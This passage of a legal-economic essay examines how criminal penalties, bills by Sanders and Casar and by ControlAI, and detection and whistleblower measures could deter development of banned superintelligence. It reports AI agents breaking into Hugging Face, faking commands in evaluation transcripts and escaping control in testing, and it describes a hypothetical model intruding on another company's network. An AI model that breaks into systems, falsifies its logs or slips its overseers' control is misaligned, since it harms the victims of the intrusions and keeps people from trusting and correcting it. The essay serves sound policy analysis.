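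If the $150 billion developer had 3 billion shares worth $50 each, a $50 billion equity fine would be 1 billion new shares. The fund would then own a quarter of the company. A founder's stake would fall from 10% to 7.5%, a loss of $3.75 billion if the company kept its value. That is more than the $2 billion the founder stood to gain, but at a 30% chance of punishment the expected loss is only about $1.1 billion.

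Coffee also thought that managers would fear a takeover by whoever bought the fund's shares. That threat would matter less at companies whose founders hold special voting rights. If the forbidden system still exists, the fund might oppose a court order to delete it, because the fund would own part of a company that profited from the system.

### The corporate death penalty

Shareholders would lose far more if the state dissolved the company. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would subject companies to a "corporate death penalty", as Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'*. The phrase generally means dissolving a company or revoking its authority to operate. Sanders's office did not explain how the punishment would work or whether the government would liquidate the company's assets, including its models.

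The usual example of a company put out of business by prosecution is Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The firm had destroyed documents about its work for Enron. *Andersen's Fall From Grace* (Brickey, 2003) recounts that prosecutors charged it with one count of obstruction of justice when plea negotiations broke down. They did so despite warnings that an indictment would destroy the firm.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002. By then almost 800 of its 2,300 clients had left, and its workforce had fallen from 26,000 to 10,000 since March, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Andersen's guilty verdict puts chill on other boardrooms*. The maximum fine was $500,000. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, as PropertyCasualty360's *A Business World Massacre* (2014) notes, but little of the firm remained by then.

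Andersen was unusually vulnerable to a conviction. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, Samuel Buell, one of the prosecutors who tried the case, later wrote that an auditor sells its reputation for honesty. A conviction would also have ended the firm's right to audit public companies. Many of an AI developer's customers would presumably keep buying its models after a conviction if the law allowed it, because the models would still be useful.

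Arthur Andersen's collapse seems to have made prosecutors more cautious. They often used deferred prosecution agreements, in which they suspend charges while a company pays and reforms. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports figures from a draft of the study. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 carried on much as before, 11 merged or found a buyer on favourable terms, and four failed for reasons other than their convictions.

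These figures may understate the danger of conviction, because prosecutors probably offered agreements to the companies they thought a conviction would destroy. Markoff would reserve such agreements for cases where a conviction threatens the company's core business. Even so, the study suggests that a conviction alone is unlikely to close a large AI developer, so a government that wanted to close one would have to do so deliberately.

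It might well hesitate if the company were worth over a trillion dollars. Pension funds would hold its shares, and hospitals and government departments might depend on its models. Coffee describes a 1979 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accepted an outcome it had gone to court to prevent, largely because a plant had closed and 1,500 people had lost their jobs. The pressure to spare a leading AI company would be far greater, particularly if officials believed the country was in a race with China.

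The economic damage might be smaller than the company's value suggests. Ernst & Young, a rival, picked up about half of the real estate clients that left Andersen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Company Fading From Big 5 Picture*. CEPR, a Washington think tank, argued in 2013 that the demand for accountants had not fallen and that other firms presumably hired more of them. Customers of a dissolved AI developer could also switch to its rivals. Unfortunately, its engineers could too, taking what they had learned from the forbidden project with them.

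The threat of dissolution could also make companies less careful. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a firm can discourage it from monitoring its staff, at least if it is a professional firm such as Andersen. An AI developer might have a similar reason to avoid internal investigations, since they could uncover evidence that leads to its dissolution.

A smaller penalty might therefore deter more, if executives believed a court would impose it. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its executives see a 1% chance of dissolution. The expected loss to shareholders is $10 billion. With a 30% chance of a $100 billion equity fine, the expected loss would be $30 billion, and the court could also remove the executives and order the company to delete the model.

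## Defining a crime that comes before the harm

Executives whose AI system killed people might be guilty of manslaughter, but only after the deaths. That would be too late for the disasters that supporters of a ban fear most, because the company might have nothing left to pay with, the courts might have stopped working, or everybody might be dead. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay, makes this objection to proposals that define the forbidden AI by its outcome, as whatever could lead to human extinction.

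Even if the courts might survive a catastrophe, the threat of punishment for causing one would be a weak deterrent. Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, courts would still be working after half of such catastrophes, and prosecutors would then have a 50% chance of convicting the chief executive. With a 20-year sentence, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 years, or about 18 days. If the training run were itself a crime with the same sentence, a 30% chance of conviction would make the expected penalty six years.

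The 18-day figure also depends on how likely the executive thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% expects less than two days in prison. The people most willing to train a dangerous system are probably those who think it is safe, so a penalty for causing harm has the least effect on them. A penalty for the training run itself could still deter them, because prosecutors could convict them even if nothing went wrong.

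Punishment after the event is more useful against smaller disasters, because courts would still exist to impose it. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them*, an opinion piece, describes scenarios in which an AI system hacks a city's traffic controls, falsifies data in a drug trial or wrecks a bank's records. It argues that fear of prosecution for such harms would make executives more careful, and that these accidents are far more likely than extinction. But drunk driving, the comparison in the title, is an endangerment offence, meaning a crime of creating a risk, whether or not harm follows.

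Mamak (2024), in *AGI crimes?*, argued that countries should consider enacting "AGI crimes" in their national criminal law to address the existential risks of AGI, as a complement to other legal responses. People who worry about these risks usually look to international agreements first, because the problem is global. One advantage of national law is speed, since a country already has police, prosecutors and prisons, while a treaty needs other governments to agree.

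### What the bills forbid

Two years later, legislators in two countries proposed crimes of this kind. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Neither seems likely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the American bill faced long odds in Congress, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law.

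The American sponsors have described superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In their press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system must exceed human performance across most domains. Both also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. The difference matters because AI that merely matches people is roughly AGI, which several companies openly say they are trying to build.

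The British definition is based on the threat to national security, not on a comparison with people. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that may differ in places from the version before Parliament, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the country's security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that was good only at hacking might qualify if it could disable all police communications, while one that outperformed people at most office work might not.

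Both definitions concern what a system could do, so a prosecutor could in principle prove the crime before any harm occurred, but this would be very hard. A jury would have to be sure that a system could defeat an army it had never fought, and the defendant's experts would say that it couldn't. So both bills also restrict precursors, which are abilities or research that might lead to superintelligence.

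The American bill lists six precursor traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and using it only inside the company would count as deployment. The ban on funding could apply to investors.

ControlAI's draft divides precursors into "skills" and "accelerants". The four skills are carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible, and the draft names automated AI research as one. The government could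 add to either list by regulation.

### Intent, recklessness and punishment

The British draft makes it a crime to work intentionally on developing superintelligence, or to do anything with reckless disregard for the risk of developing it. Helping someone else develop it is also a crime. It is no defence for a person who intends to develop it that they meant to benefit humanity or followed a voluntary safety code.

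Recklessness usually requires that the defendant knew about the risk. ControlAI would extend it to someone who failed to give a substantial risk "due consideration", if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently. An executive who never thought about the danger could therefore be guilty, which makes the standard closer to negligence. This gives executives a reason to ask their engineers about the danger, when they might otherwise prefer not to know.

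The court would presume that the risk was substantial if the defendant's work had led to a material improvement in one of the four skills. The government would also prescribe precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Failing to take them would establish recklessness if the failure was connected to the risk, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Companies could point to extra precautions of their own, but only to those meant to prevent superintelligence. The court would give a laboratory no credit for work on controlling a superintelligent system after building it when deciding whether the laboratory had been reckless.

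The American bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution. The British maximum is life imprisonment, both for developing superintelligence and for intentionally pursuing an accelerant. Since long sentences seem to deter little more than moderately long ones, the difference between 20 years and life probably matters less than how each defines the crime.

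A company convicted under the British draft could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For the hypothetical developer in the earlier example, a year of maximum daily fines would add $2.5 billion to a main fine of $5 billion. The total would still be far less than the $20 billion it stood to gain.

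The court would also have to order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of models, code, data and hardware connected with the crime, which would take away the company's gain. But the draft limits forfeiture to things used in or produced by work on "an ASI system", meaning a superintelligent one. A laboratory convicted only of automating research could argue that it never had such a system and should keep its model.

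### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a corporate crime that does require harm, modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, which Parliament created in 2023. Under that offence, prosecutors must prove that somebody associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud.

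In Slabe's version, an AI system takes the place of the fraudster. Prosecutors would have to prove that the system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system, even if only internally. They would not have to show that the system knew or intended anything, or that its behaviour met the definition of an existing crime. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe puts this burden on the company because the company holds the evidence.

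American law already has a similar offence. Congress has made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about such a failure. Slabe expects few convictions under the AI offence and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Slabe argues that no existing crime squarely fits what happened. The new offence would let a court decide whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, given that it was testing the agents with reduced safeguards.

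The harm threshold determines how early prosecutors could use the offence. If it covered a break-in that did a few million dollars of damage, they could punish near misses, much as Weil wants civil courts to do, without waiting for a victim to sue. If it required dozens of deaths, it would have most of the weaknesses of punishment after a catastrophe. At any threshold, it would do little to deter a company that expected its system to do no harm.

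### A model that unexpectedly automates research

The three designs would treat the same conduct differently. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to sell to programmers. After training, tests show that it can also choose research questions, design experiments, write the code and interpret the results for about half of the laboratory's current AI research projects. Nobody intended or predicted this. The laboratory keeps the model and begins to use it for research, at first with a person approving each plan and later without that approval. Eventually some copies of the model break into another company's network and do $2 billion of damage.

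| Stage | American bill | ControlAI's draft | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produces the ability by surprise | A forbidden system, but a crime only if the laboratory was at least reckless | A crime only if the laboratory was reckless about superintelligence | No crime |
| The laboratory learns of the ability and keeps the model | Probably a crime, since it now knowingly possesses the system | Not a crime in itself | No crime |
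| The model does research, and a person approves each plan | Probably a crime | Arguably legal | No crime |
| The model does research without approval | Probably a crime | A crime, with a maximum of life imprisonment | No crime |
| The model does $2 billion of damage | The earlier crimes remain | The earlier crimes remain | A crime if this exceeds the threshold, unless the company proves reasonable precautions |

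Under the American bill, a laboratory could say before the test that it had no reason to expect the ability. If the test finds the ability, the laboratory knows it possesses a forbidden system, so its safest course is to delete the model or report it at once. But this also gives the laboratory a reason not to run the test. A prosecutor could call not testing reckless, though the prosecutor would have to prove that the laboratory suspected what the test would show.

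The British draft is more lenient about unexpected abilities like this one. The separate crime of pursuing an accelerant requires intent, and the laboratory was trying to build a product for programmers. Automated research is also not one of the four listed skills, so that ability alone would not create the presumption of a substantial risk. But a model that has become much better at programming has probably also become better at hacking, which is on the list. The prosecutor could use that improvement to establish the risk, and would then have to show that a reasonable laboratory would have given the risk more thought or stopped.

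Once the laboratory starts using the model for research, its guilt depends on whether a person approves the work beforehand. The draft covers AI systems that act with "material autonomy", which a system lacks if a person has specified or approved its objectives, designs and methods before each material stage. A researcher who spent ten seconds approving each plan might keep the whole project legal. Under the clause on skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but the clause on automated research has no such wording. A judge might still apply the same rule, but a company's lawyers could reasonably advise that the project was legal.

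Slabe's offence affects the laboratory's choices at these stages only through the fear of later harm. It gives the laboratory a reason to confine the model securely, which might have prevented the break-in. Its advantage is that a court would judge an accident that had already happened and would not need to decide whether half of a research programme counts as automation.

### Too broad or too vague

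Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the American bill would outlaw models that companies already use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration. Whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but Schlangen thinks the word "automate" covers current models anyway.

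"Greatly" is vague, because a company cannot tell how much acceleration is too much. "Automate", as Schlangen reads it, is clear but very broad. A broad law can still deter, and the sponsors may not see the breadth as a mistake, since they also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. But I am less sure than Schlangen that the word is clear.

A model that writes the code for experiments automates part of research, and a court would have to decide how large a part is enough.

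If a law is so broad that it bans what every frontier developer already has, prosecutors would be unlikely to charge all of them, so in practice prosecutors would decide where to draw the line. A company already facing 20 years for last year's model would also have little further reason to avoid building a more dangerous one, which is the failure of marginal deterrence that Stigler described. The bill would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which could give companies a way to make existing models legal.

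ControlAI's draft could also cover ordinary work. An improvement in a skill is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase, and the draft sets no minimum level of ability. A university group that improved a model from very poor at hacking to mediocre might trigger the presumption of a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the group had behaved unreasonably, given its precautions and how foreseeable the risk was. Even so, a cautious university might not want to rely on a jury's view of what was reasonable.

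The 2025 essay responds to TsviBT, who asked in an earlier post whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are really a problem when the law uses fuzzy definitions all the time. It argues that society can absorb mistakes about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. It compares AI developers to multinationals that arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law, and warns that a ban companies could avoid 80% of the time would be useless.

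That argument assumes that a ban would rely on fines, as the EU's AI Act does. According to the essay itself, the threat of prison gives people a strong incentive not to operate close to the legal limit. By that reasoning, a vague definition is less of a problem in the two bills than in a law that only threatened fines.

A ban on superintelligence would also differ from ordinary criminal laws because it would start with no past cases to clarify its terms. Terms such as "dangerous driving" are fuzzy too, but courts have applied them to thousands of drivers, so lawyers can predict fairly well what a court will decide. There might never be many cases about superintelligence because there are so few developers, and the first could concern the system that the law was meant to prevent.

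### What an unclear line does to deterrence

The threat of punishment deters by making one choice worse than another. If a company cannot tell which choices are illegal, every choice carries some risk of punishment, and each step towards the forbidden system adds only a little to the expected penalty.

Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100, each extra point is worth $1 billion to a company, and the company's current model scores 60. The authorities are certain to examine its next model. If the law clearly forbids scores above 80, with a fine of $30 billion, the company can earn $20 billion by stopping at 80. Going on to 100 would earn $40 billion but cost $30 billion, leaving $10 billion, so the company stops at 80.

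Now suppose the law is vague, and a court is equally likely to draw the line anywhere between 60 and 100. Each extra point raises the chance of conviction by 2.5 percentage points and the expected fine by $0.75 billion. Since each point is worth $1 billion, the company goes to 100, even though the same fine worked when the line was clear.

A larger fine would fix this but deter too much. With an $80 billion fine, each extra point adds $2 billion to the expected fine, so the company stays at 60 and gives up $20 billion of work that a clear line at 80 would have allowed. The vague law deters too little or too much, depending on the size of the penalty and what the company has to gain.

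Developers with different amounts to gain could therefore respond to the same vague law in opposite ways. A founder who expected superintelligence to be worth a trillion dollars might accept the uncertainty as a business risk. A university researcher who wanted to test whether models can hack, in order to defend against them, would have little to gain and might give up the project. The British draft adds to this worry because it treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence as having committed it too. To use the defence, an engineer would have to show that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to comply with the law.

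Vagueness also makes conviction less likely. American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people cannot understand, and judges often resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a crime in the defendant's favour. Executives would know this and think punishment less likely.

### Computing limits, licences and orders

The usual remedy is a bright line, meaning a limit that anyone can check. The 2025 essay cites nuclear agreements that use measurable amounts, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Drunk-driving laws also set such a limit, so a prosecutor with an alcohol reading above it does not have to persuade a jury that the driver was unsteady.

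For AI, the most measurable limit is the computing power used in training, which California and New York already use to decide which companies their laws cover. A developer can calculate it before starting a run, so nobody could exceed the limit unknowingly. A prosecutor would need records of the chips rather than expert opinion about what the model might do.

But computing power is a poorer measure of danger than blood alcohol is of drunkenness. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a limit of 10^26 operations would permit a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^26 when the limit was set. Developers could also stay just under the limit, or divide the work among several runs and argue that each was separate. The essay predicts that company lawyers will find such gaps, and argues for limits on what a model can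 do instead, such as copy itself without help, gather resources or systematically deceive people.

Limits on a model's abilities would correspond more closely to the danger, but nobody can measure deception the way inspectors weigh plutonium. A developer also learns what a model can do only after at least some training. In the hypothetical case, a limit on automated research would have required the laboratory to stop using the model, but the laboratory could not have known from that limit beforehand which training run to avoid.

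Lawmakers could combine the two by making it a crime to train a model above a computing limit without a licence. The prosecutor would have to prove only the size of the run and the lack of a licence. A regulator would decide in advance whether the run was safe enough, and could refuse a licence without being sure beyond reasonable doubt that the run was unsafe. The American bill would require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems, whereas this licence would be required before they train them. The laboratory in the invented case could have obtained a licence honestly, and the terms could have required the laboratory to stop and report when the tests gave a surprising result.

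A regulator issuing licences would still have to make the hard judgement about danger, and a slow or overcautious one could delay plenty of useful work. A developer that found a way to build a dangerous model below the limit would not need a licence. Still, a company unsure whether its plans were allowed could ask the regulator before spending the money, which it could not do with a jury.

Clear rules also make it more reasonable to punish people without proving what they knew. The 2025 essay proposes strict liability for crossing a precise threshold. Slabe accepts strict liability for breaches such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit, but not for a serious crime, because it would convict careful laboratories along with careless ones and discourage useful work. A modest penalty for any unlicensed run, with prison reserved for people who knew they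 had no licence, would meet much of that objection.

ControlAI's draft would also make the line clear by letting the government tell a particular company where it is. The government could order a company to suspend a named activity if it reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law or likely to, and that the company's work could contribute to superintelligence. It could also issue a renewable emergency direction, lasting up to six months, when one of the listed skills approached a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no rule.

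Disobeying such an order without a reasonable excuse carries up to two years in prison. This penalty is much lighter than life imprisonment, but it would be much easier to impose, since the prosecutor would mainly have to prove that the company received the order and carried on. Disobeying the order would also make the more serious charge easier to prove against the executives, because the draft requires courts judging recklessness to consider whether the defendant ignored warnings.

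## The chance of being caught and convicted

Even a clearly defined crime leads to a conviction only if somebody detects it, the authorities investigate, a prosecutor brings charges and a court convicts. The chances of these steps multiply, as they did in Nagin's example of an ordinary offender's route to prison. For a forbidden training run, suppose they are 50%, 70%, 40% and 80%. None of the four looks hopeless, but together they give

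0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11

The earlier worked example assumed a 30% chance of punishment. At that level, a $150 billion fine, which would take everything the developer owned, amounted to an expected fine of $45 billion, well above the $20 billion gain. At 11%, the expected fine is only about $17 billion, so a risk-neutral developer would break the law even though a conviction would ruin it. The expected prison time from a 20-year sentence is 2.2 years.

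In this invented case, the decision to charge lowers the overall chance the most. If prosecutors charged everybody they investigated, it would rise to 28%. Perfect detection would raise it to 22%, and convicting every defendant would raise it only to 14%. In practice the four chances probably rise and fall together. A violation that did visible damage would be easy to detect and would put pressure on prosecutors to act, while a quiet training run that hurt nobody might have a low chance at every step.

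### What a training run gives away

A large training run is physically hard to hide. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York law, would take about 29,000 chips working for 100 days if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. The chips' seller knows who bought them, the electricity company sees the load, and hundreds of engineers and contractors know the site exists.

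But these signs show only that a company could train a large model. A developer with 500,000 chips would need about 6% of them for this run and would use the rest to train models the law allows or to answer customers' questions. From outside the building, the forbidden run would look like ordinary business. A secret start-up would find it harder to hide, because an unknown company buying 29,000 chips would attract attention.

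Better training methods weaken the physical signs every year. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as assumed in the previous section, about 3,200 chips would be enough after two years. The new method itself may exist only as a few pages of code. Internal use is also hard to detect, because a company that never releases a model has no customers to notice what it can do, and the chips look the same from outside whether the model is doing AI research or summarising emails.

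The timing of discovery also matters. If the authorities have a 15% chance each month of discovering a forbidden project, they have a 48% chance of discovering it during a four-month training run and an 86% chance within a year. Discovery after the run ends still adds to an executive's risk of prison, but it comes too late for the authorities to stop the run.

ControlAI's draft bill for the UK tries to make offenders easier to catch and convict by placing duties on companies that supply computing power. The government could put major suppliers on a register, and each registered supplier would have to record who its customers were, how much computing power they received and, as far as the supplier knew, why they wanted it. Any supplier, registered or not, would have to tell the government if it knew or suspected that a customer was using its chips for a crime under the bill. Banks have a similar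 duty to report suspicious payments.

Monitoring by suppliers of computing power would probably work best against customers who rent unusual amounts of it and cannot explain why. A frontier developer can say that it is training a language model, which is what everybody expects it to do. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside supplier to become suspicious. The government could register that developer as a company that controls computing power, but would then depend largely on the developer's own account of how it used its chips.

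### What developers did not notice themselves

That account may be wrong even if the developer is honest. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach in July 2026. That figure needs some caution because it comes from the sponsors of a ban. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that METR's outside assessment did not determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour. Slabe recounts that Anthropic found three earlier intrusions by its own models only because the OpenAI case prompted it to review old test runs.

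Outsiders noticed some incidents before OpenAI did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes an independent researcher in Germany who found suspicious activity from May that he says OpenAI missed at the time. In another incident, OpenAI's employees realised that its AI was responsible only after an AI safety group had found the activity, according to two people familiar with the matter.

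These breaches should have been easier to detect than forbidden training, because the agents left traces on other organisations' computers, which a training run inside one company's network does not. But nobody had much reason to look for such intrusions before July, and developers presumably look harder now. Inspectors would also have to decide how far to trust a developer's logs. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained commands that the agents had successfully faked, though METR called this small-scale.

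A company can detect an incident without anyone else finding out. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026, alleging that the company had missed warnings before the attack. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, adds that OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. If so, about two-thirds of the incidents stayed private until investigators asked.

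### How much corporate crime stays hidden

The proportion is similar for accounting fraud. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undiscovered. In 2002 the firm's clients all had to find new auditors, at a time when investors and journalists were suspicious of any company Andersen had audited. Fraud at these companies was therefore more likely to be discovered than fraud elsewhere.

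If, for example, the intense scrutiny exposed fraud at 6% of Andersen's clients while normal scrutiny exposed it at 2% of other companies, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of all fraud, and less if the new auditors missed some too. From the real data, Dyck and colleagues concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered in normal times. They estimated that 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

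The method assumes that Andersen's clients were about as honest as other auditors' clients, but a lax auditor might have attracted dishonest ones. Still, public companies have auditors, analysts and investors who make money by finding false accounts, and they seem to miss much of the fraud. A forbidden training run has a physical footprint that false accounts lack, but nobody yet makes a living by looking for one. If the chance of detection is one-third instead of one-half, the overall chance of conviction in the opening example falls from 11% to 7.5%.

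### Employees, inspectors and confessions

Employees are well placed to close this gap. In an earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees accounted for 17% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of financial markets, for only 7%. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result.

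Money appears to make employees more likely to report fraud. An American who reports fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. This is especially useful in healthcare, where the government pays so many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries.

AI engineers can be very well paid, so protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade them to report a crime. The SEC pays whistleblowers at least 10% of the money it collects in large cases. At that rate, an engineer who reported a forbidden training run would receive $500 million from a $5 billion fine, far more than the $2 million the senior engineer in the earlier example stood to gain. But a reward tied to the fine could tempt an engineer to wait until the crime became more serious, and a ban on superintelligence depends on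 early reports. A fixed reward for reporting early would avoid this problem.

Small changes in people's willingness to report can have a large effect. In the earlier example of twenty indispensable people, the chance that all of them stayed and kept quiet was about 12%. If protection and rewards raised each person's chance of refusing or reporting from 10% to 20%, that figure would fall to about 1%.

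ControlAI's draft would require the government to set up secure, anonymous reporting channels and to make retaliation a crime, but it mentions no rewards for whistleblowers. They would get immunity from prosecution if they had acted in good faith and taken reasonable steps to prevent breaches. This helps an engineer who objects at once, but one who worked on the project for six months before coming forward might not qualify, even though that person would probably have the best evidence.

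Inspectors can check what employees report. Under the draft, they could enter business premises, copy records, and require a developer to let them operate and test any AI system. They could also forbid the developer from watching or recording the test, so it couldn't train the next model to pass. They could visit registered suppliers of computing power without suspecting a crime. The government could also order a company to preserve data, which matters because the most important evidence, the model itself, is a file that somebody could delete in minutes.

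Governments can also reward offenders for confessing. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has given automatic immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that reports it before an investigation begins, and has extended the immunity to employees who cooperate. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) examined two decades of American cartel cases and found that discoveries rose just after the new policy, then fell below their old level. This pattern is consistent with leniency exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones. Using a model, Miller estimates that the detection rate rose by 62% and the rate of cartel formation fell by 59%.

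Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so these figures depend on the statistical model used to estimate them, and a fall in discoveries could mean that cartels had learned to hide better. The larger difficulty for AI is that a cartel needs at least two companies, each of which can report the other, whereas a developer can train a forbidden model alone. The people who could report it are its own staff, its suppliers and perhaps its investors.

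ControlAI's draft would reduce the liability of anyone who gave useful information about another person's offence before becoming a suspect. American cartel policy offers immunity instead, but only to the first member to confess. Cartel members hurry to confess because the second may get much less. The British draft does not limit its benefit to the first person, so an engineer could wait to see whether the authorities showed any interest, at the risk of becoming a suspect and losing the reduction.

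The draft's separate provision for accidents would let a developer that had taken the prescribed precautions report an unintended result without fear of being charged. The laboratory in the previous section, whose programming model unexpectedly learned to do research, would then have a reason to tell the government and less reason to avoid the test. But the draft leaves the details to later regulations, and a company's lawyers would want to read those before advising anyone to report a result that might carry life imprisonment.

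### When a heavier penalty makes conviction less likely

Becker worried that juries would refuse to convict when the penalty was extreme. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, built this into the economic model. Jurors want to be more certain of guilt when a conviction would do more harm to an innocent defendant. Raising every penalty to the maximum can therefore reduce convictions so much that it encourages crime.

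A longer sentence can make a conviction less likely. Jurors who think convicting an innocent person is four times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if they are more than 80% sure of guilt. If the sentence becomes five times as long and they therefore consider a wrongful conviction 20 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, they should want to be more than 95% sure. A prosecutor who can make them 90% sure would then no longer get a conviction.

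There is historical evidence that severe penalties can make juries less willing to convict. In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) used records from London's main criminal court from 1715 to 1900. They found that juries generally became more willing to convict as Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another. The effect would presumably be smaller in an AI case, because a prison term is much milder than hanging. But the evidence would often consist of experts disagreeing about what a model could do, which would leave jurors plenty of room for doubt.

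Severe penalties also give offenders more reason to hide their crimes. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) argued that the best fine may be below the largest possible one because offenders spend money on avoiding punishment, and society gains nothing from that spending. If concealment cuts the chance of punishment from 30% to 10%, it is worth $1 billion to a company that faces a $5 billion fine and $30 billion to one that could lose its entire $150 billion. A developer willing to spend up to $30 billion on concealment could move a project abroad or pay its staff generously for their silence.

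Under ControlAI's draft bill, hiding or destroying required records carries a maximum of two years in prison, while developing superintelligence carries life. An executive who expects the records to prove the larger crime would do better to destroy them and accept the two years. Stigler's point about marginal deterrence therefore applies to the cover-up as well as the crime. A court could reduce the problem by treating missing records as evidence of guilt, though a criminal court can do this only to a limited extent.

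### Safety reports as evidence

The most worrying effect may be on companies that try to find their own mistakes. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that monitoring staff prevents some crimes but also uncovers evidence of those it doesn't prevent. If a company is liable for every offense by its staff, however hard it tried to prevent crime, monitoring can increase the penalties it expects to pay.

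If a company doesn't monitor its staff, they might commit ten violations, of which the government detects 30%. At $100 million per detected violation, the expected fines are $300 million. Monitoring reduces the violations to six but raises detection to 60%, so the expected fines rise to $360 million, and the company also has to pay for the monitoring. A company that cared only about money would stop monitoring. If the fine were $1 billion, monitoring would add $600 million to the expected fines instead of $60 million.

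Lower fines for companies that report their own violations can reverse this. If the fine falls to $50 million for violations that the company detects and reports, and all the detected violations come from its own reports, monitoring reduces the expected total to $180 million. Arlen and Kraakman later recommended reduced penalties of this sort. Similarly, the Justice Department's Criminal Division has promised since May 2025 not to prosecute companies that promptly report their own crimes, cooperate and repair the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as especially serious misconduct. Building a forbidden superintelligent system would surely count as especially serious misconduct, so the promise might not cover the companies whose reports mattered most.

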